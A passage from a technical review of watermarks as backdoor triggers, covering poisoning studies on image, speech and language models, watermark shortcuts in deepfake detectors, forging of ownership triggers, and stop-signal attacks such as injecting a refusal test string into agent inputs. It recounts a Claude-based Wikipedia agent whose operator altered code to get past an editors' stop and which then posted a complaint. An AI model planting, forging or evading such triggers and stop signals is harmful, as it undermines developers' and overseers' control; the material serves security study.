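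Even when the watermark is invisible, a person who checks the examples one by one can still spot a wrong label, such as a terrier labeled as a tractor.

*Spy-Watermark* (2024), an early attempt to build a more durable trigger, trains its own watermark. One network adds the watermark to a picture. The training procedure then damages the picture at random by erasing a quarter of it, resizing it, adding noise or rotating it, and a second network tries to recover the watermark. The paper reports tests on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs and ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate was 100% on all three, with clean accuracy of 94.7%, 100% and 93.2%. The paper compares its models with other backdoored models but not with a model trained on clean data, so it is uncertain how much the backdoor reduces normal performance.

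The success rate stayed at 99.9% or higher after noise, rotation and resizing. Erasing part of the image reduced it to 34.1% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on the other two datasets. The tests did not include JPEG compression.

High success rates on damaged pictures can be misleading. In the same comparison, the older attack by Li, Li and colleagues had a 99% success rate on partly erased CIFAR-10 pictures, but its clean accuracy on them was 10.1%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. That model was probably putting nearly every damaged picture in the attacker's class, marked or not. Spy-Watermark's clean accuracy on partly erased pictures was between 43% and 77%, so the same effect may explain some of its success there.

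### Three watermarks in an image editor

An attacker can use an existing watermarking system to make the trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three such systems, StegaStamp, RoSteALS and VINE. They tested them on InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction, such as "change the church to a mosque". They trained the model to ignore the instruction and return one fixed image whenever the picture contained the watermark. They suggest that people could use this mechanism to stop others from editing their photographs.

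The team fine-tuned the editor on 10,000 pairs of original and edited pictures, with 10% of the originals marked with the same 100-bit message, and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. An attack counted as successful if the output's pixels were close enough to those of the fixed image. With StegaStamp, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time and misfired on 0.0% of unmarked pictures. These rates were 89.4% and 0.3% with RoSteALS, and 55.2% and 11.4% with VINE.

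Clean performance is harder to measure for an editor than for a classifier, because an instruction can have many good results. Chen, Huang and colleagues used automatic scores based on CLIP, a model that compares pictures and text. For how well the edit matched the instruction, the original editor scored 0.207, while the backdoored versions scored 0.208 with StegaStamp, 0.211 with RoSteALS and 0.194 with VINE. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the StegaStamp and RoSteALS versions as comparable to the original. But the similarity between the edited picture and its source fell from 0.822 to 0.759 with StegaStamp and 0.745 with RoSteALS, so these two editors seem to have altered more of each picture than the original did.

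The team then damaged the marked pictures before giving them to the StegaStamp and RoSteALS versions of the editor. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Change to the marked picture | StegaStamp | RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Part of the picture erased | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Changed brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
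| Changed contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blurring | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

A trigger like this would often survive a typical website's compression, but not cropping. A service that crops every upload would disable most such attacks, even if it didn't know about them.

These results depended on a changed training objective as well as poisoned data. The team added a term that directly compares the pixels of the output with those of the desired picture. With the editor's usual objective alone, the success rate was 62.4% for StegaStamp and 34.2% for RoSteALS, and the misfire rates rose to 11.2% and 30.1%. An attacker who can slip pictures into someone else's training set but can't control the training should expect results closer to these.

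VINE's poor performance seems to come from how the editor, InstructPix2Pix, processes images. It compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and edits that. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the latents of each picture with and without its watermark. StegaStamp, the most successful trigger, changed the latent most. They infer that a watermark works better as a trigger the more it changes the latent.

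The amount a watermark changes the visible picture is a poorer guide to its strength as a trigger than latent distance. RoSteALS altered the pixels more than StegaStamp on a standard measure of image quality but was the weaker trigger. VINE altered them least. Its designers built it to survive AI editing, and its own decoder is trained to find it, but too little of the watermark seems to reach the part of the editor that would have to react. The comparison covers only three watermarks, and Chen, Huang and colleagues present the link between latent distance and trigger strength as an assumption that their results support.

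A watermark that works well for its owner can work badly as a trigger. The owner has a specialised detector to read the signal, but an attacker needs the victim's model to pick it up with whatever it already uses to process its input.

The StegaStamp and RoSteALS editors could also distinguish between watermarks. The team paired each hidden message with a different fixed image, and the success rate stayed about the same as they added more pairs. A trigger could therefore be one particular message instead of the mere presence of a watermark.

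### A speech watermark as a trigger

*Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a realistic poisoning attack because the attacker changes only 1% of the training data and does not alter the training process. The paper used AudioSeal, an existing speech watermark, against models that recognise spoken commands and models that identify speakers. The attacker added the watermark to some recordings and relabelled them as the word "left" or as one particular speaker.

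The experiments covered two types of model on two datasets for each task. The attack success rate ranged from 89.6% to 99.0%, and clean accuracy from 84.0% to 95.2%. Models poisoned with older audio triggers had similar clean accuracy, but the results again include no model trained on clean data for comparison. On the smaller set of spoken commands, the attack succeeded about half the time with only 0.5% of the recordings poisoned.

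To test robustness, Chen, Lin and colleagues filtered out sound above 3,800 hertz before the model received it. In one test, this cut their trigger's success rate from 95.1% to 44.6%, while the rates for three older triggers fell below 10%. They also pruned the trained model, removing parts of it, which left the success rate at around 70%. They report no tests with audio compression or background noise, both of which might affect a recording before it reaches a real system.

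A second version, which used an AudioSeal generator fine-tuned for the attack, sounded better and kept a 53.5% success rate after filtering. It did worse than the simpler version in six of the eight tests, although according to the abstract, fine-tuning also brings a much higher success rate.

Chen, Lin and colleagues made the AudioSeal signal five times stronger than normal, both in training and when triggering the backdoor. They don't report whether the much weaker signal in an ordinary AudioSeal watermark would have any effect on their models, which matters for attacks that use someone else's watermark.

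### Can a language model learn a keyed pattern?

A text watermark gives a model much less signal to detect than an image or audio watermark does. StegaStamp and AudioSeal add a signal to the content, and a neural network can respond to that signal directly. Text with a green-list watermark only contains more green tokens than expected by chance, and the model doesn't have the key that identifies them.

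The model wouldn't need to learn the whole pattern, though. In the example passage used earlier, 140 of 200 tokens are green when chance would give 100. Suppose that training has taught a model whether the token is green at n of these positions, and that 70% of those tokens are green, as in the passage as a whole. The expected score based on those positions alone is

z = (0.7n − 0.5n) / √(0.25n) = 0.4√n

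The z-score is 2 with 25 known positions and 4 with 100, so a model that had learned an eighth of the pattern in the passage would have some evidence that the text was watermarked.

This is more realistic when the watermark uses little context. If a single preceding token determines the green list, the model has to learn about pairs of tokens, and common pairs appear thousands of times in a large training set. With the four-token context used in the SynthID-Text experiments, the model would need to have seen the same five-token sequences in training, which is far less likely. It would also have to learn to add up the evidence across a passage, guided only by the attacker's chosen answer.

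Results with ordinary classifiers suggest that an attacker might be able to train a model to recognise a watermark. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that BERT, a small language model often used for classification, learned from 2,000 labelled samples to separate marked from unmarked text. It was right 80% to 83% of the time on new text from the OPT model. But this watermark chooses its favoured words based on the topic of the text, which probably makes it easier to learn than a pattern that changes at every token. An error rate of nearly one in five would also make the trigger unreliable. *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (2024) uses a trained classifier as its official detector, but its watermark comes from instructions in a prompt, not from a keyed green list.

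Some watermarks may be practically impossible for a model to learn. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proposes a scheme whose output is computationally indistinguishable from the model's normal text, meaning that no feasible computation can tell them apart without the key. Training a neural network is a feasible computation, so if the guarantee holds for as many samples as an attacker can collect, no amount of poisoning could turn the watermark into a trigger. SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting gives a weaker assurance, because with a fixed key the same context still favours the same tokens.

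### Traces of a watermark in trained models

The best evidence that a model can absorb a keyed pattern comes from research on unauthorised copying. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the owner of a watermarked model could tell that someone else had trained on its output. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a green-list watermark that depends on the two preceding tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text.

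The normal detector found little in the new model's answers. A more sensitive test feeds watermarked text through the fine-tuned model and checks at each position whether the token it predicts next is green. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the model predicted green tokens more often than chance could plausibly explain (p < 10⁻⁵), even on texts it had not seen in training. An owner who could see only the model's answers and didn't know which texts it had trained on needed at least 10% of the data to be watermarked for a similar result.

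The trace became much weaker when the watermark used more context. In one comparison, Sander and colleagues trained the model entirely on watermarked text and examined 30,000 tokens of its output. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and only about 0.04 with four. A second type of watermark showed the same decline. This fits the earlier argument about recurring token sequences, and it suggests that a scheme with four tokens of context, such as SynthID-Text, would make a poor trigger, although Sander and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text itself.

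Further training on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) deliberately trains models to write watermarked text and finds a similar limitation: the models lose this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Models can learn a strong watermark, but they need many more samples to learn one that distorts the text less. DITTO, the forging method described earlier, also relies on models learning watermarks through training.

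These findings concern what a model writes or predicts. Sander and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves differently when given watermarked input, and they did not train it to give an attacker's chosen response. Tending to choose green tokens is not the same as recognising watermarked text, but the two could be connected, because a model with that tendency will predict watermarked text slightly better than unmarked text. Poisoned training might attach a behaviour to that difference, but nobody has published a test of this.

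### Writing style as a trigger

Language models can learn triggers that are spread across a whole text. Wei, Fan and colleagues showed this with BadStyle, an attack that uses one of six writing styles as its trigger, including those of the Bible, Shakespeare and legal documents. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a poisoned model and a company uses it to handle customer support. The attacker then sends a ticket written in the chosen style, which makes the model include a sentence promoting a website in its reply.

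The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a poisoning rate of 20%. Ordinary poisoned training was unreliable because the added sentence was only a small part of each answer and had little influence on the average error. On Llama 3.1, Shakespearean requests triggered the backdoor only 11% of the time. They then added two terms to the training objective, one to make the attacker's sentence more likely after requests in the chosen style and one to make it less likely after normal requests. This raised the success rate to 94%, with a misfire rate of 7.5%.

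The backdoors also worked on customer support tickets, a type of text the attacker had not used in training. The biblical style trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four models and misfired on at most 2.5% of normal tickets. An automatic measure of the quality of normal replies hardly changed. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, uses Gen-Z slang as its style trigger.

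A recognisable style is much easier for a model to learn than a watermark. Language models have trained on plenty of Shakespeare before an attacker poisons them, so the poisoning only has to connect a familiar category to a new behaviour. But no model has already learned to recognise the green list of a secret key.

The closest comparison to a watermark in these experiments is text that an AI model has rewritten without adopting a particular style. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such text as a trigger for text classifiers and reported results comparable to those of other attacks on five datasets. Wei, Fan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting and tried the same trigger on models that write answers. Even with the improved objective, it worked on only 17% to 61% of the rewritten requests in their main test.

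On the support tickets, the success rate of the rewriting trigger was much higher, at 55% to 99%, but three of the four models also reacted to more than 70% of the tickets that nobody had rewritten. These models had learned to add the sentence to almost any ticket, and could barely tell GPT-3.5's writing from the original. If a model struggles to recognise another model's style, a watermark designed to leave the text looking normal should be even harder to recognise. However, the training set had only about 500 examples, and an attacker with many more might do better.

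Wei and colleagues also planted backdoors without any training. In the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, they hid an instruction to add the attacker's sentence whenever a request was in the chosen style. With biblical style, this worked 90% of the time on GPT-4. The method doesn't work for a keyed watermark, because the model can't identify the green tokens from a description in a prompt. It would need the key and a program to do the calculation, which amounts to running a detector.

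### Using another company's watermark

The image and speech experiments assume an attacker who chooses the watermarking tool. The attacker can pick one whose watermark the victim's model can detect reliably, set the watermark's strength and hidden message, and use the same encoder to mark both the training data and the later trigger, so they don't need to forge or steal anything. The watermark serves only as a well-made invisible trigger, and the attack doesn't depend on whether any company uses it on its products.

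An attacker who wants a model to react to the watermark on Claude's or Gemini's text has fewer options. They can easily collect watermarked text, but they can't make the watermark five times stronger, as Bloodroot did, or replace it with one that suits the victim's model better. If the watermark suits that model as poorly as VINE suited the image editor, poisoning will work badly or not at all.

Attackers also lack suitable unmarked text. To learn only the watermark, a model needs marked and unmarked text that is otherwise alike, but *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* points out that deployed systems mark their output consistently and never reveal unmarked versions. An attacker could use human writing as the unmarked half, but a classifier trained that way would mostly learn to tell one source or subject from another. A model poisoned with Claude's output, for example, might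 learn to react to Claude's vocabulary and sentence structure rather than the watermark.

A model with that habit would react to text copied from Claude, but not necessarily to another model's text with a forged Claude watermark. Anthropic introduced the watermark gradually, which may make this problem avoidable. People who saved a Claude model's output before Anthropic began marking it, and who collect more from the same model now, have both unmarked and marked text. Comparing the two would be fair only if nothing else about the model had changed.

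The watermarks best suited to being triggers may also be the easiest to forge. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, study an attacker who reads the published design of a text watermark before choosing an attack. The attacker rewords the text to erase watermarks that are hard to learn, and forges those that survive rewording. Every existing scheme they compared failed against one attack or the other. An attacker looking for a trigger would want the second kind of watermark, which is durable and which a model can learn. However, the attacker in the paper learns the watermark in order to write it, and Carmona and colleagues did not train a model to react to it.

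Even a successful backdoor would be hard to keep secret. The best triggers are rare, so that nobody sets them off by chance during testing. Claude's watermark appears in so much ordinary writing that if a model stopped working or changed its answers whenever it received marked text, its developers and users would probably see this happen within days. The backdoor would therefore suit only an attacker who wanted the model to react to all of Claude's output, or who combined the watermark with a second, rarer signal.

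## Models that react to a watermark without an attacker's training

A model can react to a watermark even when no attacker has poisoned its training data. Sometimes this happens by accident. If nearly all the fake examples in a training set carry a watermark and the real ones don't, a model can learn to detect the watermark. In other cases, the owner of a model or dataset has planted a trigger to prove theft later. Either way, an attacker only needs to find out what the model reacts to and add it to an input or, in some cases, remove it.

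### Learning the watermark instead of the fake

Chatterbox, a free speech generator from Resemble AI, adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every clip it makes. Developers of deepfake detectors use clips like these as examples of fake speech and ordinary recordings as examples of real speech. A detector can then separate the two groups by recognising the watermark, without learning how synthetic speech sounds.

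In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) tested this with AASIST, a published detector design, and ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. They trained one detector on the original collection and another on a version in which every fake carried the PerTh watermark. They also trimmed the silence from the start and end of each recording, because earlier detectors had learned to use its length as a clue.

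The table gives their *equal error rates*. A detector scores how fake each recording seems, and its owner chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector mislabels the same share of real recordings as of fake ones. Random guessing gives 50%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test recordings | Trained without watermarks | Trained with marked fakes | Retrained with both classes marked |
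|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, only fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% | Not reported |
| ASVspoof 2019, nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| ASVspoof 2019, only real speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% | Not reported |
| ASVspoof 2019, everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% | Not reported |
| ASVspoof 2021, nothing marked | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild, nothing marked | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

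The detector trained with marked fakes looked almost perfect when the test fakes carried the same watermark. Without the watermark, it missed 80% of fakes at its normal threshold, compared with 37% for the detector trained without watermarks. It also classified 58% of marked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3%. An attacker could therefore pass off a fake as real by removing its watermark, or discredit a genuine recording by adding one.

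The 74.6% is worse than guessing because the detector tended to rate marked real speech as more fake than unmarked fake speech. Two other detector designs behaved similarly. Their equal error rates were 0.3% and 0.5% on marked fakes, about 20% and 22% on fakes without a watermark, and 80% and 67% when only real speech was marked.

Müller and Debus say that watermarks barely affected the detector trained without them, though its error rate ranged from 10.7% when only fakes were marked to 16.4% when only real speech was. PerTh may therefore make even a detector that wasn't trained on it slightly more likely to classify a recording as fake, although the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs. Training on marked fakes had a far greater effect.

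### A commercial detector with the same weakness

Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector through its public interface. They built WASP, a collection of about 7,000 clips made from about 1,400 real and synthetic utterances. It includes each utterance without a watermark and with each of several watermarks, so any difference in the detector's results between versions of an utterance must come from the watermark.

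Adding the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English recordings raised the share judged fake from 4% to 13%. The share was 10% with SilentCipher, 7% with AudioSeal and 0% with WavMark. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech from Chatterbox and related generators, which all add PerTh by default.

This is closer to a complete attack than the poisoning experiments in the previous section. PerTh is in everyday use, the detector was a commercial product, and nobody had deliberately trained it to react to the watermark. The attacker also doesn't need to forge the watermark, because anyone can run the PerTh software on any recording.

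But the effect was small. PerTh changed the overall count by nine recordings and AudioSeal by only three, which could easily be chance. When the recordings carried all the watermarks at once, including PerTh, the detector judged only 8% to be fake. If it had simply learned to recognise PerTh, it should have judged about as many to be fake as with PerTh alone, unless the other watermarks interfered.

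The commercial detector caught nearly all the fakes whether or not the watermark had been removed, probably because it had learned other signs of synthesis from a much larger training set. So only one of the two failures has appeared in a deployed product.

The work is a preprint, and Müller is affiliated with both Resemble AI and the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. In a summary for Resemble AI under the same title, Müller (2026) notes that the preprint has not been peer-reviewed and that outsiders can't check the vendor's explanation.

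### Disturbance without a learned association

A watermark can also cause errors in a detector that wasn't trained to associate it with fakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Duke Kunshan University studied this in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025). They applied nine watermarking methods to three test collections, marking the same proportion of real and fake speech so that a watermark didn't indicate which was which. The detectors were trained on unmarked speech.

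Watermarking 75% of the recordings raised the equal error rate of one of these detectors from 3.02% to 3.68% on the LA part of ASVspoof 2021, and from 7.32% to 8.46% on In-the-Wild, a collection of deepfakes and real speech from the internet. Another set of watermarks raised these rates to 9.94% and 13.41%.

In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from WavMark alone. It raised a similar detector's error rate from 2.86% to 29.33% on the same part of ASVspoof 2021, but only from 7.45% to 8.11% on In-the-Wild. They suggest that detectors rely on subtle clues in clean studio recordings, and that a watermark easily disturbs these clues, while the noisier recordings in In-the-Wild already require more robust ones.

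The results are hard to reconcile. When Zhang and colleagues marked 75% of the recordings, about one in eight carried WavMark. If WavMark raised the error rate on those recordings to 29%, the overall rate should have risen by roughly three percentage points, but it rose by only 0.66. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, the error rates of all seven detectors rose from between 2% and 11% to between 29% and 31%. Such similar final rates suggest a common cause in the test recordings or their processing.

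Even a large disturbance of this kind would be a poor trigger, because an attacker needs the model to react in a known direction, as it would if it had learned to associate the watermark with a particular output. An equal error rate does not show whether the watermark makes a recording seem more real or more fake.

### What retraining repairs

Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by retraining the detector on two copies of the training set, one unmarked and one in which every recording, real or fake, carried PerTh. Half of the real recordings and half of the fake ones were therefore marked, so the watermark no longer helped the detector tell them apart. Its error rates on unmarked speech returned to about those of the detector trained without watermarks (last column of the table). Adding PerTh to real speech now changed the share that the detector judged fake by less than one percentage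 point.

Zhang and colleagues had less success when they marked half of a training set with their mixture of watermarks. One detector's error rate on unmarked speech from ASVspoof 2021 rose from below 1% to 3.84%, although the detector improved slightly on In-the-Wild. Müller and Debus used only one watermark and kept an unmarked copy of every recording, which may explain why their detector's performance did not drop in the same way.

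Zhang and colleagues got better results by first training a detector on unmarked speech, then adjusting only its middle layers on the half-marked set, with penalties for drifting far from the original weights and outputs. When 75% of the In-the-Wild recordings were marked, this reduced the error rate from 8.46% to 7.92%, with almost no loss on unmarked speech. But on watermarks it had not trained on, the adjusted detector had a higher error rate than the original, 14.78% compared with 13.41%.

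Training on one watermark may therefore give little protection against another. A developer whose fake examples carry several watermarks would probably have to add each one to real speech too. That is easy with PerTh, but not with a watermark whose maker keeps the encoder private.

None of these experiments involved text. Training a detector of AI-written text on recent Claude output and human writing could create the same imbalance, but a keyed text watermark is probably much harder to learn, for the reasons in the previous section.

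### Triggers that owners plant

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple ownership watermark for image classifiers. The owner collects a *trigger set* of 100 abstract pictures, gives each a random label such as "automobile", and trains the model on them along with the normal data. To check a suspected copy, the owner shows it the pictures and counts how many receive the planted labels.

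When trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the marked model gave all 100 abstract trigger pictures their planted labels, while an unmarked model gave only 7% of them those labels. On ordinary test pictures, the marked model was 93.8% accurate and the unmarked model 93.4%. After further training on a different collection of photographs, the marked model still gave 72% of the trigger pictures their planted labels, although Adi and colleagues had to keep its original output layer for this test. A developer who builds on somebody else's model could therefore inherit its trigger.

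A trigger set like this is almost useless to an attacker because the model has memorised particular pictures. Someone who obtained them could only make it mislabel those 100 abstract images.

Dataset owners use a more flexible trigger, a pattern that works on any picture, including one that an attacker supplies. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) describes how the owner poisons a small share of a public dataset before releasing it, so that any model trained on the dataset acquires a backdoor that the pattern activates.

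Owners also mark language models. *CTCC* (2025) plants behaviour that the owner can trigger with specially written queries. It does this through instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and responses.

### Forging an owner's trigger

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, showed that someone accused of using a marked dataset can make a different trigger that has the same effect. The forger in their scenario is the accused developer, who has the public dataset and full control of the model trained on it. The attack works as follows:

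1. The forger searches the dataset for marked pictures by looking for unusual high-frequency signals, which many added patterns leave behind. On CIFAR-10 this was 90% accurate for the simplest type of pattern and more than 99% accurate for the other five.
2. The forger runs the marked pictures through the accused model to find out which label they trigger.
3. The forger trains a second model on the remaining, unmarked pictures.
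4. A small neural network generates a new pattern from random noise. Its training rewards patterns that make the accused model respond as it does to the owner's pattern, but leave the clean model's responses unchanged.

The forged patterns looked clearly different from the owners' patterns. Across two image collections and two model designs, the forgeries produced the target label 86.9% to 100% of the time, compared with 81% to 100% for the owners' patterns.

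To prove that a model trained on their marked data, an owner compares its responses to pictures with and without the pattern. The claim passes a statistical test if the pattern makes the target label much more likely. But the test uses only the model's responses, so a forged pattern that produces the same responses also passes. In one CIFAR-10 test, the p-values for the original and the forgery were both about 10⁻¹⁷³. When models returned only a label, without probabilities, the test failed for one of the 32 combinations of pattern, dataset and model, and it failed for both the owner's pattern and the forgery.

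Li, Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that any scheme relying only on a model's responses is open to forgery. The theorem assumes that the forger has already found a different pattern with the same effect, so most of the evidence that forgery is possible comes from the experiments.

Earlier work had forged the evidence used to prove ownership of marked models. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) reports counterfeits that passed two ownership checks 100% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes one method that leaves the model unchanged and gradually alters ordinary pictures until the model gives them the labels the forger wants.

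A forger may not need a planted backdoor. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) explains how to claim ownership of an unrelated model with *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes calculated to cause a particular mistake. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, including models that nobody marked, so a successful forgery doesn't prove that a model contains an ownership trigger. The patterns that Li, Liu and colleagues made had no such effect on their clean models, which suggests that the patterns exploited something specific to the accused models. Running the same generator against a model that had never seen marked data would show how much the patterns' effect depended on the backdoor.

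The owner could win the dispute by registering the pattern with a trusted timestamp before releasing the dataset. This would show whose pattern came first, but the model would still react to both.

### What an outsider could do with the trigger

An outsider who wants to misuse a dataset trigger can probably copy the original pattern instead of forging one, by downloading the same public dataset and finding the marked pictures. A fixed patch in the corner would be especially easy to copy, and it should work on any model that learned the backdoor, without access to the model's weights. Li, Liu and colleagues tested the search for marked pictures but not its use for copying a trigger.

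Language models can reveal their triggers too. Lucas and Havens (2023), in *GPTs Don’t Keep Secrets*, planted ownership triggers in small GPT-Neo models trained to summarise conversations. Some triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", and others were odd three-word phrases such as "moon bad name". When the models wrote without a conversation to summarise, they often produced their own triggers. For nearly all the models with phrase triggers, the phrase was among the ten most distinctive three-word sequences in the output. Rare tokens were harder to identify, but models that reliably reacted to them still wrote them in about 20% of texts.

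The damage is usually limited because the owner chooses a harmless response, such as a wrong label on an abstract picture. An attacker who copies the trigger gets only that response, which can't shut down an agent or unlock a file unless other software acts on the label.

But even an ordinary label can be harmful in the wrong setting. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* that ownership triggers in datasets let an adversary choose a model's answer. For instance, if the owner of a traffic-sign dataset had picked "speed limit" as the target label, anyone with the trigger could make the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

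Li, Bai and colleagues propose giving the marked training pictures random labels instead of a single target label. The model then makes scattered mistakes on pictures with the pattern, and the owner checks whether the pattern lowers the probability of the correct answer. An attacker could still cause errors but couldn't choose which ones. The researchers also designed a version that keeps the correct labels, which is harder to notice but less effective.

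### Testing for accidental and planted triggers

Accidental shortcuts and ownership triggers both arise because the training data links a mark to a particular answer, as in deliberate poisoning. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal either one. The shortcut even raises measured accuracy if the fakes in the test set carry the same watermark as those in the training set.

A developer can check for a shortcut by comparing how the model classifies the same recordings with and without each watermark that its training data might contain. The test has to include watermarked real speech and unwatermarked fakes, because ordinary datasets may contain neither. It should also use the threshold the product will use. When Müller and Debus watermarked both the real and the fake recordings, the affected detector's equal error rate was only 17.4%, but at its normal threshold it still classified 58% of the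 real recordings as fake.

Finding an ownership trigger is harder because the developer may not know what to add. With an image dataset, they can search for marked pictures before training, as the forgers did, or copy a suspicious pattern onto new pictures after training and see whether the model's answers change. With a language model, they can generate a lot of text and look for unusually common words or phrases. That would probably miss a trigger like the one in *CTCC*, which depends on how the turns of a conversation relate.

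A developer can remove an unwanted shortcut without objection, but the owner of an ownership trigger wants it to stay. The *CTCC* design aims to survive further training, pruning, merging with other models and input filtering, which also makes it harder for an honest developer to remove.

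## Forged stop signals: the kill-switch scenario

The most obvious use of a watermark trigger is to make a system stop working. Suppose a developer programs a customer-support agent to halt when an incoming message carries an AI watermark, to avoid endless exchanges with other bots. Anyone can then shut the agent down by sending it a few paragraphs of watermarked text. If the agent instead discards watermarked messages, an attacker who gets a watermark onto another customer's complaint can cause the agent to discard it. Both are *denial-of-service* attacks, which make a system unavailable without breaking into it.

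An attacker can usually shut down an agent with a page of genuine output from Claude or Gemini instead of a forgery, because it doesn't matter what the text says. Forging a watermark becomes useful when the attacker wants the system to discard a particular document, which has to carry the watermark and still look like the original.

There is no published case of such an attack. The closest evidence comes from two other kinds of stop signal. One is a fixed string that Anthropic published for testing, and the other is ordinary sentences on web pages that make agents refuse to continue.

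### Proposals for built-in stop triggers

*Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, a May 2024 blog post by Chen, proposes deliberately planting "emergency switches" in AI models that might resist being turned off. A developer would train the model to run code that ends its own program when a chosen trigger appears. The training works like the poisoning described earlier. In Chen's example, the trigger is the rare token "SolidGoldMagikarp" and the response is the Python command for quitting. Chen credits Andrew Garber with the shutdown version of the idea.

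Chen's main reason for using a backdoor is that the model shouldn't be able to find it. The post cites a theoretical result that backdoors are computationally hard to detect in general, and concludes that even a model with full access to its own weights couldn't discover the switch. This is too strong, because a problem can be hard in general but easy in many particular cases.

Chen also lists limitations. If the model has already copied itself, the switch stops only the copies that receive the trigger. If the model runs in pieces on many machines, the switch may stop only one piece. Retraining can remove the backdoor. Ordinary users might set off the switch by accident, so Chen recommends trigger tokens that almost never occur in normal English.

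Attackers choose their triggers in a similar way. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that uses the word "dormant" as its trigger, chosen after comparing word frequencies in three large collections of chatbot conversations. A watermark like Claude's is too common to be chosen this way.

The post doesn't discuss outsiders who set off the switch on purpose. Anyone who might need to use a stop trigger has to know it, and once they use it, anyone who can read the model's input can see it too.

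### Anthropic's test string

Until spring 2026, Claude had a working stop trigger that anyone could use. Starting with the Claude 4 models, separate classifiers can cut off a reply while Claude is still writing it if they detect a possible policy violation. The developer's software then receives part of an answer and a code for "refusal", with no explanatory message. Anthropic's documentation gave developers a fixed string of characters that caused such a refusal, so that they could test how their software handled one without writing a prompt that really broke the rules.

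The string also worked when it came from somebody else. Software often combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside documents into a single prompt, and the string could be in any of them. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists four ways for an attacker to put it there:

- a form field whose contents the software copies into its prompt
- a support ticket, wiki page or other document that the software looks up to answer a question
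- the output of a tool, such as an error log
- a group chat in which one user can add to the history that everyone shares.

A single copy of the string could cause lasting damage, because chat software usually resends the earlier conversation, including the string, with each new message. Anthropic warned in its documentation that refusals would continue until the software removed or changed the refused turn.

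Some website owners used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat window showed a message that safety filters had paused the conversation. But the method was unreliable. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag for computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one. One commenter worried that somebody would release a tool to strip the string out.

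In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that was writing articles in breach of the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent fell silent after an editor used the string, and another editor then blocked its account. About a week later, the agent returned to answer a question on its talk page, which it could still edit. This time the string had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. An editor found evidence in the project's public code history that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

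The agent's blog also describes the incident. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom reports that the agent's session ended without an error message whenever a scheduled task fetched the talk page. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the first fix tried was to remove its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, perhaps because the string was already in its saved context. The operator solved the problem by clearing the context and replacing the string in new material before it reached the model. An AI agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, but the change to the code matches what The Wikipedian found. Malwarebytes reports that the agent also described ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

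There is less evidence for a third use. Frichette mentions a report of malware that contained the string but gives no details. The string was presumably there to stop Claude-based tools from analysing the file.

The string could also have stopped an audit. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the record can look like a normal completion.

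Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, so the string no longer causes the refusal.

### What a watermark would share with the test string

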